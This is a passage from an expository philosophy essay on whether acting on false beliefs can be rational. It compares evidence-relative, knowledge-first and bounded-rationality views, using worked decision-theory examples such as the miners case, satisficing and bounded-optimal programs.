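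These worries may extend beyond Comesaña's theory. *Reflection, fallibilism, and doublethink* (2023) argues that parallel reasoning applies to any view on which a rational agent can be wrong about what her evidence is. That includes the view that evidence is knowledge, since people are sometimes wrong about what they know. If this is right, these worries give no reason to abandon Comesaña's theory for that one.

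### Marbles, razor blades and allergies

Marushak's more basic complaint is that the marble case isn't a full decision problem, because Comesaña never says how likely the marble is or how bad it would be. Suppose that candy is worth 1 to Tomás, refusing it is worth 0, a marble in the mouth is worth −1, and the chance of a marble is one in a thousand. Eating is then worth 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998, which fits Marushak's earlier point that it could be the best choice even with the marble in the table. If the marble is instead a poison pellet worth −10,000, eating is worth 0.999 − 10, or about −9, and he should refuse. Leaving the pellet out of the table would make eating the best choice, but Marushak notes that when the stakes are this high, it is no longer clear that we would call him rational for eating something because it looks like candy.

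The choice between the cinema and the park is a full decision problem, and leaving out the broken promise changes the answer. But the two options are almost tied, and few people will have firm intuitions about which is rational. Bernie's case has the same weakness. If gin and tonic is worth 10 to him, plain tonic 0 and ale 9, then a glass with a 99% chance of containing gin has an expected value of 9.9, and he should take it even if he isn't certain that it contains gin. He should choose the ale only if it is worth more than 9.9 to him, and then it doesn't seem so odd for a cautious man to choose it.

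Marushak's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose experience does give Tomás the evidence that this is candy. The candy could still have razor blades inside. People don't normally consider that, but he can't see inside the candy. Nor does his experience rule out a fatal allergic reaction to a sweet he has eaten safely many times. If he needs evidence that the candy isn't really a marble before he can ignore that possibility, he seems to need evidence against these possibilities too, and he doesn't have it. Inferring from past sweets that this one is safe wouldn't give him that evidence, because Comesaña doesn't count inferred conclusions as evidence.

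Fernández-Vargas finds a related gap even in the claim that experience justifies Tomás in believing it is candy. Comesaña says that when a zoo visitor sees a zebra, her justification for believing it is a zebra depends on her justification for believing it isn't a painted mule. By the same reasoning, Tomás would need independent justification for believing that Lucas isn't handing him a marble, such as Lucas's past honesty. But Comesaña requires only that Tomás have no evidence of a trick. If Tomás needs the independent justification and lacks it, he is no longer rational according to the theory.

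Schroeder (2021), in *Experientialism Unidealized*, agrees that evidence can be false but thinks the search for a list of ignorable possibilities is a mistake, because which possibilities you may ignore depends on the decision. When you decide whether to carry an umbrella this afternoon, you rightly ignore the possibility that you will die this morning. But if you ignored it when deciding whether to start your life insurance before lunch, you would put off paying, and you could do so again every half-day forever.

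On Schroeder's account, to believe something is to be disposed by default to ignore the alternatives. A person can rationally have this default and also override it, as a surgeon does when she double-checks which knee to operate on although she already knows. A person can also rationally rely on something for a limited purpose without believing it. Engineers, for example, assume classical mechanics when they build bridges.

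This is one way to avoid the razor blade problem. Tomás may be justified in ignoring the possibility of razor blades when deciding whether to eat a sweet, even though nothing in his evidence rules it out. But we then lose a general rule for telling which possibilities an agent may ignore, and Schroeder doesn't think there is a tidy one. He allows that Comesaña's theory may still be a useful idealization. Comesaña defended the theory against both Schroeder and White in *Reply to my critics* (2023).

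### Someone who would rather not know

A belief can fit someone's evidence only because he avoided collecting more. In *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, the social theorist Jon Elster therefore adds a condition about how much evidence the agent collects. He considers an act rational when it is the best way to carry out the agent's desires given his beliefs, when the agent's evidence justifies those beliefs, and when his desires and the limits on available information justify the amount of evidence he collected.

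Suppose a man is going for the weekend to his cabin, which has an old gas heater. The heater worked last winter, and we can assume that this justifies a credence of 0.95 that it is safe. A warm evening is worth 10 to him, a cold one 0, and a leak that puts him in hospital −100. On Friday a shop in town offers him a tester that would show whether the heater is safe, at a cost of 1. He doesn't buy it, because he doesn't want to hear bad news. On Saturday, with no shop nearby, he lights the heater.

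Lighting the heater has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is better than a cold evening. His credence fits his evidence and his act fits his credence, so he does nothing wrong on Saturday. But if he had bought the tester, he could have expected 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5, since he would have lit the heater only if it was safe. By Elster's condition, he went wrong on Friday by not buying the tester.

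The condition doesn't exclude everyone who avoids finding out, because Elster takes the agent's desires as given. Suppose the man dreads the test so much that its value to him falls by another 5, to 3.5. His desires then justify his ignorance. Anyone who still thinks he ought to have checked must appeal to a duty to inquire that doesn't depend on what he wants.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a duty. McWilliams (2023), in *Evidentialism and Epistemic Duties to Inquire*, describes traditional evidentialists as holding that we can epistemically assess only how a person's beliefs relate to his evidence. On their view, any fault is in the man's conduct, not his credence. McGrath, in *Evidentialism and Having Evidence*, also defends evidentialism but argues that justification and epistemic obligation differ. If so, the man's credence could be justified even though he ought to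 have found out more.

Elster's demand is also hard to reconcile with evidence that makes people certain. If the man were certain that the heater was safe, lighting it would be worth 10 and testing it first only 9, so he would have no reason to test it, however cheap the tester or however bad a leak would be. Likewise, if the surgeon were certain, she would be wasting her time by looking at the knee again. An agent made certain by false evidence will see no point in the check that would expose it, unless she sometimes overrides her beliefs in the way Schroeder describes.

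The man with the heater at least knew what the test cost, how reliable it was and what was at stake. Elster thinks people rarely know such things outside repetitive, stereotyped choices. To decide how much evidence to collect, they would need to estimate what the missing evidence is worth, which itself takes time and evidence. There may be a best amount, but people usually can't find out what it is and often have to act without knowing it.

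## The view that acting on a false belief is at best excusable

The philosopher Timothy Williamson defended Factualism, the view that our evidence is what we know, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Nobody can know something false, so on this view "this is candy" was never part of Tomás's evidence. Philosophers call this approach "knowledge first" because its supporters explain evidence, and often rational belief and action, in terms of knowledge.

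They agree that nobody should blame Tomás, but they think he still broke a rule and has at most an excuse.

### Evidence and reasons that have to be known

Cohen and Comesaña (2013), in *Williamson on Gettier Cases in Epistemic Logic and the Knowledge Norm*, quote a short argument by Williamson against rational false belief. Truths never entail a falsehood, so if our evidence consists only of truths, it can give a false belief only partial support. Williamson sees no reason to think that rationality ever requires us to hold a belief with only partial support.

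Cohen and Comesaña answer with an example. You seem to see a red table in front of you, nothing suggests a trick, and everyone around you says they see it too. They think you would be a paradigm of irrationality if you still didn't believe there was a table, even if there were no table. They also point out that Williamson once wrote of someone rationally believing that he knows there is snow outside when there is none. Williamson now thinks such beliefs only appear to have full support. Whether that makes them irrational depends partly on whether rational belief needs full support. If we may believe what our evidence makes merely very likely, a rational belief can be false even when all our evidence is true.

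Hawthorne and Stanley (2008), in *Knowledge and Action*, propose a matching rule for action, that you should treat something as a reason for acting only if you know it. They start from the way people criticize each other. Hannah leads Sarah down a street on a hunch that their restaurant is there, but it isn't. Sarah will naturally say that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, because she didn't know the restaurant was there. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe is negligent, even if it turns out to be safe.

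Hawthorne and Stanley also describe a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a prize of $5,000, so that each ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Someone offers you one cent for yours. You reason that you will lose, that a losing ticket is worth nothing, and that you should therefore take the cent. Your belief that you will lose is 99.99% likely to be true, but the reasoning is absurd. Hawthorne and Stanley explain this by saying that you don't know you will lose. You would also keep the ticket if you maximized expected utility, so this case alone doesn't show that we need their rule. In another of their cases, someone offers $5 for a ticket worth $2 on average, and you sell because you "will lose". You have done the right thing for a bad reason, and a calculation of expected utility doesn't reveal that the reason is bad.

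The rule allows acting under uncertainty. A driver at a fork whose evidence makes it 0.7 probable that the restaurant is on the left may turn left. He can't use "the restaurant is on the left" as his reason, but he can use the fact that it is probably there, or that most of the people he asked pointed that way, since he knows those things. The woman who goes to the cinema on the dry day also follows the rule, because she acts on a probability that she knows. She breaks it only when her friend breaks his promise and she has treated his plan as settled.

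### Blameless but wrong

Hawthorne and Stanley argue that a justified belief isn't enough to act on. Their example is another woman named Hannah, whose husband Mordechai goes missing in a war. After five years she reasonably assumes that he is dead and remarries. Hawthorne and Stanley think that when he returns, he can fairly complain that she shouldn't have remarried without knowing that he was dead. Not everyone will side with Mordechai, but his complaint at least makes sense.

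The knowledge-first view therefore needs a way to say that someone like Hannah acted wrongly without blaming her. Littlejohn's *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses* starts from J. L. Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses, which are two ways of defending what we have done. We justify an act by accepting responsibility for it but denying that it was bad, and we excuse it by admitting that it was bad but denying that we are fully responsible.

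Littlejohn, in *A justification for excuses*, applies this view to two people who use force because they believe they are being attacked. Agnes knows that a man is attacking her. Bertrand has similar information and abilities, but the man in front of him only looks like an attacker. A bystander ought to help Agnes but stop Bertrand. The innocent man keeps his right not to be attacked, so Bertrand violates a duty to leave him alone. Littlejohn describes Bertrand as a justified person whose act is unjustified, because he does everything we could expect of him but still acts wrongly. If a justified belief always justifies the acts it makes rational, then Bertrand's belief that he has to use force can't be justified either.

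This may sound harsh on Bertrand, because many familiar "excuses", such as insanity or being a small child, suggest that something is wrong with the person. Littlejohn calls these exemptions. They show that someone lacks the capacities needed to answer for what they do. An excuse in Littlejohn's sense assumes that the person has those capacities, so it can apply to Bertrand even if he is a sober, sensible and well-rested adult.

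Littlejohn also thinks that our sympathy for deceived people, including the demon's victim, doesn't show that they met the standard. But it doesn't show that they broke it either, so we need another reason to think they did. In Bertrand's case, the other man's rights give us that reason. The woman at the cinema has violated nobody's rights, and no bystander has a duty to force her to go to the park. Littlejohn's analogy is therefore less convincing when a choice affects only the person making it.

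Williamson gives a more general account of excuses, with three kinds of norm. The primary norm for belief is to believe only what you know. The secondary norm is to be disposed to follow the primary one, and the tertiary norm is to do what a person with that disposition would do. According to Dykstra's *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, Williamson holds that a belief is justified if it satisfies the primary norm and merely excused if it satisfies only the tertiary one. The woman satisfied the tertiary norm, since a person disposed to believe only what she knows would also have trusted the friend.

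Why isn't doing what a rational person would do simply rational? Williamson imagines a device that scrambles a rational person's short-term memory. While it runs, she might believe anything, including things it isn't rational to believe. Comesaña doubts that she is still rational then. Dykstra argues that the unjustified beliefs in Williamson's cases don't satisfy the tertiary norm once we state it carefully, so we need another reason to deny that meeting this norm justifies a belief.

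### The cinema when the friend's word is false

Comesaña applies Williamson's view to the choice between the cinema and the park. Comesaña's own theory borrows Williamson's idea of a single correct probability function, but on Williamson's view the woman should apply that function to what she knows. If her friend will keep his word, and she knows this because he told her, then his plan is part of her evidence. She can drop the columns in which he breaks his promise, and the cinema scores higher than the park, 8.2 to 8.1.

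If he is going to break his word, she doesn't know his plan, so those columns have to stay. But she still knows what he said, and the columns' weight depends on how probable his plan is given that he said it.

If his word makes the plan 0.99 or 0.9 probable, her expected utilities are the same as those already calculated for a credence of 0.99 or 0.9 in his promise. The table lists them next to the results for a promise she knows to be true.

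| How probable his word makes his plan | He will keep his word, and she knows it | He will break his word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Cinema, 8.2 to 8.1 | Cinema, 8.136 to 8.108 |
| 0.9 | Cinema, 8.2 to 8.1 | Park, 8.18 to 7.56 |

With the more reliable friend, she ought to go to the cinema whether or not he keeps his promise. If he breaks it, she is still right to go, although she is wrong to be certain of his plan. With the less reliable friend, she ought to go to the cinema when he keeps his word and to the park when he doesn't.

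### A fact she cannot know

Comesaña objects that the woman with the less reliable friend can't tell whether the promise is true on a given day. When it is false, she doesn't know her friend's plan, but her evidence suggests that she does. Comesaña proposes that a fact can affect what it is rational for someone to do only if she could rationally believe that fact at the time. It would be irrational for the woman to believe that she doesn't know her friend's plan, so her not knowing it can't make the park the rational choice.

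On the days he keeps his word, going to the cinema is worth 8.2 on average. On the days he breaks it, going to the park is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.9. If he keeps his word nine times in ten, an agent who always obeyed the rule would average 0.9 × 8.2 + 0.1 × 8.9 = 8.27, compared with 8.18 for going to the park every time. To gain the extra 0.09, she would have to detect his broken promises in advance, and if she could do that, she would have better evidence than we have supposed.

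Williamson's defenders reply that every standard has this problem. Williamson argues that any condition, even one in our own minds, can hold without our being able to tell. Hawthorne and Stanley adapt one of his examples, in which someone slowly warms up until she no longer feels cold. There is a last moment when she is certain that she feels cold, but she can't tell which moment it is. If she ought to act on her own credences, what she ought to do also depends on something she can't always know.

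Comesaña accepts that people can follow a rule and sometimes make mistakes, but he objects that it would sometimes be irrational even to try to follow this one. It also matters how often the problem arises. Few choices depend on exactly when someone stops feeling cold, but false beliefs that we would have counted as knowledge if true are common. Comesaña gives the example of a son who takes the car keys from the table while his parent is in the shower.

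### From probable to certain

The cinema ranks highest on the good days because the woman knows her friend's plan, which therefore has probability 1, even though his promise supports it only to degree 0.9. Comesaña regards this as overconfidence, which his own theory avoids by not counting inferred conclusions as evidence.

The error could also spread. Williamson had warned that if evidence included every justified true belief, each conclusion would become evidence for the next in a "chain reaction". Alvin Goldman noticed that the same could happen if evidence includes everything we know, even by inference.

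A defender can deny that the woman ever knows her friend's plan from a promise that makes it only 0.9 probable. The park would then be the right choice every day. In this example, the verdicts for true and false promises differ only if she can know his plan when his promise makes it less than about 0.986 probable. But different utilities could raise this threshold, so the problem returns unless knowledge requires evidence that rules out error.

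If everything we know has probability 1, we should bet on it at any odds. Hawthorne and Stanley need a reply to this problem, and they suggest that knowledge depends partly on what is at stake. Someone might know that a promise is true when the stakes are low, but no longer know it when they are high. They also suggest judging a choice separately from the person's character. It might be correct to accept an enormous bet on something you know, even if doing so reveals a habit that would ruin you in a case where you only thought you knew.

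One could instead limit evidence to what we know without inferring it from anything else. Comesaña agrees that this removes the overconfidence. But it doesn't help Tomás if his belief that he was holding candy came straight from looking. He didn't know it was candy, and he has no earlier evidence, like the friend's promise, to rely on. We could give him whatever credence the rest of his knowledge supports, but that treats his belief as if he had inferred it, and again makes his rational choice depend on something he can't know. Or we could say that no credence is rational for him, but then nothing he does is rational when his choice depends on that credence. The woman with the Ouija board was in a similar position, but she had caused her own trouble and could escape it by thinking better, while Tomás can do nothing about his.

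### Explaining the choice

Comesaña also imagines questioning someone who obeys Williamson's rule perfectly. Rain is likely, her friend has said he will be at the cinema if it rains, and she is heading for the park. She says that the park has the higher expected utility given what she knows. But she admits that her friend is exceptionally honest and that she has no reason to doubt him this time, and she has no answer when asked why she doesn't take him at his word.

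Comesaña argues that appealing to excuses doesn't help. The woman who trusts her friend and goes to the cinema might have an excuse, but that can't explain why going to the park, which looks senseless, should be the rational choice.

The example is less damaging than it looks, because it combines two different kinds of friend. If he is completely honest, his word may well make his plan more than 0.986 probable, and under the rule she should still go to the cinema. If his word is good only nine times in ten, she can reasonably answer that he sometimes lets people down and that she likes the park almost as much. But she can't explain why she would have gone to the cinema if his promise had been true, since everything she could cite as a reason would have been the same.

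Lasonen-Aarnio, in *The Prescriptive and the Hypological*, defends a knowledge norm for belief but thinks "blameless" is too little to say for people like this woman. She also assesses their dispositions, meaning the ways of believing and choosing that their beliefs and choices manifest. We assess a disposition by comparing its results across a range of relevant cases with those of the other dispositions the person could feasibly have shown. For beliefs, knowledge ranks highest and false belief lowest, with suspended judgment and true belief short of knowledge in between. If trusting an honest friend does as well on this test as any other disposition open to the woman, her belief is reasonable, even though it breaks the norm.

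An agent can show a good disposition and still get a bad result, or the reverse. Lasonen-Aarnio describes a careful borrower who returns the wrong book because a trickster has swapped the covers. A careless borrower, who can't remember which book he promised to return, grabs one at random from a shelf full of other people's books and happens to pick the right one. The careful borrower showed the better disposition, even though only the careless one kept his promise.

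Lasonen-Aarnio accepts that someone with massively misleading evidence may be unable to satisfy both standards, because the reasonable belief may be false and so not knowledge. This makes her view more plausible than one on which the deceived are merely excused, but also closer to Comesaña's. Both philosophers judge the woman's trust in her friend positively in some respect, but they disagree about whether she broke a further norm by being wrong.

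Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord argue that deceived people do act on true reasons, namely facts about how things appear to them. Lord concedes Comesaña and McGrath's point that such facts favour taking the glass less strongly than real gin would. He replies that the reasons against taking it are weaker too, because they are also facts about appearances, so the balance stays the same.

González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Rationality, Appearances, and Apparent Facts*, points out that a deception may weaken the reasons on only one side. Someone might learn the reasons for an act by sight and the reasons against it by hearing. If his eyes deceive him but his ears don't, only the reasons for the act become weaker. The reasons against it may then outweigh them, even though the act still seems perfectly rational. González de Prado Salas keeps the idea that reasons are facts but concludes that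 rationality is a response to apparent reasons.

### The miners

On Williamson's view, the right choice depends on the facts that the agent knows. A more demanding view holds that you ought to do whatever is best by the fact-relative standard. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010) call this view objectivism in *Ifs and Oughts*.

The case of the trapped miners was a problem for Parfit's test, and it is a bigger problem for this view. Parfit credited the case to Donald Regan. In Kolodny and MacFarlane's version, ten miners are together in one of two shafts. Flood water is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft.

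| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 saved | 0 saved |
| Block shaft B | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves 0.5 × 10 = 5 miners on average and blocking neither saves 9, so the rescuer should block neither. Blocking a shaft would save more on average only if she were more than 90% sure that the miners were in it. But objectivism implies that she ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in. Though she doesn't know which one that is, she does know that blocking neither, the act she should choose, is not the best one.

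The rescuer has no false beliefs, so nobody has deceived her as Lucas deceived Tomás. She is also hard to excuse, since Hawthorne and Stanley themselves say that a doctor who knows he doesn't know a needle is safe has no excuse for using it. If she had a duty to block the right shaft, she would be breaking it knowingly. Williamson's decision theory avoids the problem. She knows that the miners are in one of the shafts but not which, so blocking neither has the higher expected value, 9 compared with 5 for blocking either one. One can therefore hold that evidence is knowledge without being an objectivist.

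G. E. Moore defended objectivism by arguing that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something if it is probably the best thing to do. Kolodny and MacFarlane note that this doesn't help the rescuer, because she is certain that blocking neither is not the best thing to do. They think Moore's reply fails in other cases too. A driver approaching a blind crossing on a country road shouldn't speed through, even if he is almost sure that no car is coming and so that speeding through would be best.

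According to Allan Gibbard, the problem is that the facts about which act is best give only a ranking, while a choice under uncertainty also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose that speeding through saves the driver time worth 1, but he has one chance in a hundred of meeting a car, an outcome worth −1,000 to him. Speeding is then worth 0.99 − 10, or about −9, against 0 for slowing down. If the hazard were a muddy puddle, an outcome worth only −5, speeding would be worth 0.99 − 0.05 = 0.94. The outcomes have the same ranking and probabilities in both cases, but he should slow down only for the car.

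Most defenders of the objective "ought" therefore also accept a subjective one. The rescuer objectively ought to block the right shaft, because that is best, but she subjectively ought to block neither, because that makes sense given her information. Littlejohn similarly says that his knowledge norm concerns what is objectively right, and that critics who care about the subjective sense are discussing something else.

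Kolodny and MacFarlane object that distinguishing a subjective "ought" from an objective one fails to make sense of advice. The rescuer says that she ought to block neither shaft. Someone who knows where the miners are replies, "No, you ought to block shaft A." He seems to disagree with her, but if she means the subjective "ought" and he means the objective one, both are right and he is wrong to say "no."

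Two senses of "ought" may not be enough. Suppose the adviser doesn't know where the miners are but understands the water better than she does. He can see that if she blocks neither shaft, a clay wall will collapse, sealing A and flooding B. If she blocks B, all the water will go into A. If she blocks A, the sandbags will eventually give way and the water will divide between the shafts, so nine miners will survive whichever shaft they are in. With even odds on where they are, blocking A saves 9 and each alternative saves 5 on average, so he tells her to block A. But blocking A is best neither on all the facts nor on her information, so he must be using a third "ought", and further advisers would require more. Kolodny and MacFarlane instead keep a single "ought" and revise the logic of "if". They deny that we can always infer "we ought to block A" from "if the miners are in A, we ought to block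 A" and "the miners are in A".

Lasonen-Aarnio's account separates the best act from the sensible one without adding another "ought" for each body of information. The rescuer would like to save all ten miners, but no way of choosing open to her would reliably pick the right shaft. Lasonen-Aarnio allows that a choice can manifest the best feasible dispositions even when the agent knows the result won't be the best possible. A rescuer disposed to block a shaft at random in such cases would save five miners on average, while one disposed to block neither would save nine. This explains what is good about blocking neither shaft, but it doesn't explain the advice about the clay wall. The adviser still seems to be right about what she ought to do, though he is neither praising her dispositions nor telling her which act is best on all the facts.

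## The view that the standard depends on limits of information and computation

The rescuer at the mine has three options and two places where the miners might be, so she can find the best option in her head. Most choices are harder. A driver with 20 parcels to deliver before she returns to the depot has more than a billion billion possible routes. She may know the length of every road and still falsely believe that the route she picked is the shortest. Her evidence is enough to determine which route is shortest, but she hasn't worked it out, and she shouldn't try if doing so by hand would take all day.

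On the view that rationality is bounded, whether an agent chose well depends partly on what she could find out and calculate. A false belief can then be acceptable even when her own evidence refutes it, if working that out would take too much time or effort.

### Choosing what is good enough

Economists traditionally assumed an "economic man" who knows his options and can calculate which one is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices carry out such calculations. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that requires only the information and computing capacity that people and other organisms have.

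His alternative starts with an aspiration level, the least that the agent will accept. Someone selling a house, for example, might take the first offer of at least $15,000. Simon later called this satisficing.

Simon points out that a seller who would rather have $25,000 than $16,000 often can't compare all her offers, because they come one at a time. If she knew how likely each offer was on each day, she could calculate the best minimum price to set each day. He proves that this minimum equals the amount she can expect to get if she refuses that day's offers and sets the best minimum on every later day.

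Suppose that one offer arrives on each of three days, that each is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000, and that she must accept whatever comes on the third day. If she waits until then, she can expect $15,000. On the second day she should therefore refuse only $12,000, so before that day's offer arrives she can expect (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000)/3 = $16,000. On the first day she should therefore accept only $18,000, which gives her an expected price of (18,000 + 16,000 + 16,000)/3, or about $16,667. If she instead takes the first offer of at least $15,000, she can expect about $16,333, which is only 2% less, and she doesn't need to know any probabilities.

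She would do worse with a badly chosen level, such as $20,000, because she would always reach the third day and get $15,000 on average. Simon suggests that people's aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so a seller who keeps getting low offers will eventually settle for less.

Chess players also look for a good move rather than the best one. Simon estimated that in the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ variations. By looking for a clearly winning position and checking only the replies that might prevent it, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

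In 1956 Simon added that the environment determines how simple a workable rule can be. An animal that needs only food, and lives where food is fairly common, can wander at random until it sees some and then go to it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, review over 60 years of research on such rules. They find that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. It can do better when nobody can foresee every outcome or compute the best option. (Simple rules sometimes even predict better than complex ones.)

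### The right choice and a sensible way of choosing

Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) separates the quality of a choice from the quality of the thinking behind it. Simon calls a choice substantively rational if it is appropriate to the agent's goals in the circumstances. His example is finding the cheapest diet that contains enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Given the prices and nutritional contents of the foods, the right answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes. He calls a choice procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation, whether or not it is the right choice.

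Simon's substantive rationality is close to the fact-relative standard, since he says that people who can't foresee the future can't be substantively rational. (Comesaña and McGrath use "substantive" differently, for rationality that depends on a person's reasons and evidence.) The woman who went to the cinema on the dry day made the wrong choice in Simon's substantive sense, but her choice was procedurally rational if relying on the forecast was a sensible way to decide. The same goes for her trust in her friend on the day he broke his promise.

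Simon sees no point in telling the driver to take the shortest route if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of effort, and he thought that none could for large routing problems. Software has since found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of places, so what counts as too much effort depends on the machine. A driver working with a pencil may still do best to go to the nearest remaining address each time.

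### Missing information and missing calculations

The woman at the cinema on the dry day lacked a piece of information, and expected utility theory allows for missing information. The driver has all the information she needs but hasn't done the calculation. Ordinary expected utility theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that agents see every logical consequence of what they believe, an assumption philosophers call logical omniscience.

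Savage saw that this was a problem for his own theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes a 1967 passage in which he imagines someone betting on a remote digit of pi. The theory requires her to know the digit already, because it follows from the definition of pi, but in practice she would have to compute it. Savage thought this would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

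Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $20 and computing it costs $30. A guess is worth $2 on average, while computing the digit loses her $10, so she should guess. It seems sensible for her to have a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits, but this breaks the rules of probability, which give every logical truth a probability of 1 and so require her to be certain of the correct digit.

The evidence-relative standard has the same problem. Comesaña's measure of evidential support is also a probability function, so it gives the correct digit a probability of 1 whatever the agent's evidence is, and by this standard she should bet on that digit.

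The statistician I. J. Good suggested that she imagine an accomplice who knows the digit but won't tell her. She can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without breaking any rule. But this changes what she is uncertain about, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Other statisticians keep logical omniscience as the ideal and measure how far a person's credences fall short of it. On this view, her credences are a small failure of rationality, though they seem to be exactly the ones she should have.

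Savage wondered whether his theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes. He suspected that this would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

### The best program for a machine

Good also proposed maximizing expected utility after subtracting the cost of deliberation. Simon agreed that one could describe satisficing this way, but thought the practical problem was still to devise a procedure someone could use. He had also argued in 1955 that agents generally don't know what further search would cost them.

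Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that Good's proposal has another problem, because choosing what to think about also takes time. A chess player would need to work out which lines of play are worth examining before she examined any of them, and that may be harder than choosing a move. They therefore apply the standard to the program that produces an agent's thoughts and acts, rather than to each thought or act.

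Take a machine M, the set L of all programs that it can run, and a range of environments E that it might face, each with a probability p(E). Let V(l, M, E) be the utility of everything that happens when the machine runs program l in environment E. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average utility:

$$l_{opt} = \arg\max_{l \in L} \sum_{E} p(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

A perfectly rational agent instead follows the best possible rule f for turning observations into acts:

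$$f_{opt} = \arg\max_{f} \sum_{E} p(E)\, V(f, E)$$

The second formula doesn't mention a machine, so the best rule may be one that no machine can follow in time. A chess program that always finds the right move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of the programs it can run must have the best average result under tournament conditions.

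The best program can change with the environment even if the machine stays the same. Russell and Subramanian discuss a machine that reads addresses and has to put each letter in the right bin before the next one arrives. They also give an example of three decision procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn average rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 if they finish. Suppose these are three ways of reading an address. If the next letter always arrives after exactly 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure is best. If it is equally likely to arrive at any moment within those 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The better program then uses the 5-second procedure, even though it gives worse answers than the 7-second one.

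Bounded optimality puts no direct requirement on beliefs, so a program can meet the standard while relying on false ones if no other program the machine could run would do better on average. The standard does not excuse every limitation, however, because a badly written program on a fast computer fails it.

However, a machine's ability to run the best program doesn't mean anyone can find that program. Russell and Subramanian prove which programs are best for some simple tasks, like mail sorting, but they say they can't yet identify the best chess program for the 8-megabyte computer. If it is unfair to expect the driver to find the shortest route, it may also be unfair to expect her to find the best method of choosing one.

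The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people in their resource-rational analysis, set out in 2020. They ask which mental procedure, or heuristic, a person with a given brain should use. If H is the set of heuristics that brain B can carry out, s is the situation the person starts in, and E is the environment, the best heuristic is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result}) \mid h, s, B, E] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost} \mid h, s, B, E] \Big)$$

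The first term is the average utility of the result, and the second is the average utility lost to the time and mental effort used in reaching it. To use the formula, researchers make assumptions about the brain's operations and the time and effort they take, calculate the best heuristic, and compare it with what people do. If the two don't match, they revise the assumptions and try again.

### Deciding from one sample

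Suppose you have to join one of two queues, and your evidence makes it 0.7 probable that the left one is faster. You can't find that number by introspection, but you can imagine how the queues might move. Each time you do, there is a 0.7 chance that you imagine the left one moving faster. Psychologists call each imagined outcome a sample.

People often seem to decide from one or very few samples, which looks careless. In *One and Done?* (2014), Edward Vul, Noah Goodman, Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum used a calculation, rather than a new experiment, to examine whether it is. They assumed that an agent makes many decisions by sampling and that samples take time, then worked out how many samples per decision would earn the most in the long run.

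With one sample, you join the left queue 70% of the time and the right queue 30% of the time, so you are in the faster queue with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A second sample doesn't help, because when the two disagree you have to toss a coin. With three samples, the majority favours the left queue 78.4% of the time, and you are right with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3, or about 0.61. Even with unlimited samples, you would be right only 70% of the time.

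Suppose acting on a decision takes 10 units of time and each sample takes 1. The table shows the results of spending 1,430 units on decisions like this.

| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Time per decision | Decisions made | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% | 10 | 143 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| One | 58% | 11 | 130 | 75.4 | 54.6 |
| Three | 61% | 13 | 110 | 67.5 | 42.5 |

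One sample gives the most successes, even though it is less accurate than three. Vul and colleagues similarly found that making many quick decisions from very few samples can be the best long-run policy, under reasonable assumptions about how long samples take.

If you base your belief on your one sample, it will be false 42% of the time, and 30% of the time you will believe the less likely of the two options. Believing the less likely option is irrational by the evidence-relative standard, even when it turns out to be true. On the bounded view, the method that produced the belief can still be the best available.

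The table counts only successes, though. If a wrong decision loses as much as a right one gains, the net result per 1,430 units is 20.8 with one sample, 25.0 with three, and 25.7 with five. The advantage of one sample also depends on being able to use the time saved. Someone making a single important decision cannot make up for a mistake over many similar choices.

### When a rational method produces an irrational act

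Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes a woman booking a hotel room for a conference. She takes the first one she finds that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She passes up an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, and books a barely adequate one near her price limit. Satisficing in this way was a sensible way to choose a hotel, but she had more reason to book the $100 room and would probably switch if someone showed her the comparison.

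The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that the rational thing is "to be irrational" when deliberation is not worth the effort. Simon avoids this apparent contradiction by counting a choice as rational if the method that produced it was rational. On this view, the woman who booked the room acted rationally if satisficing was rational for her.

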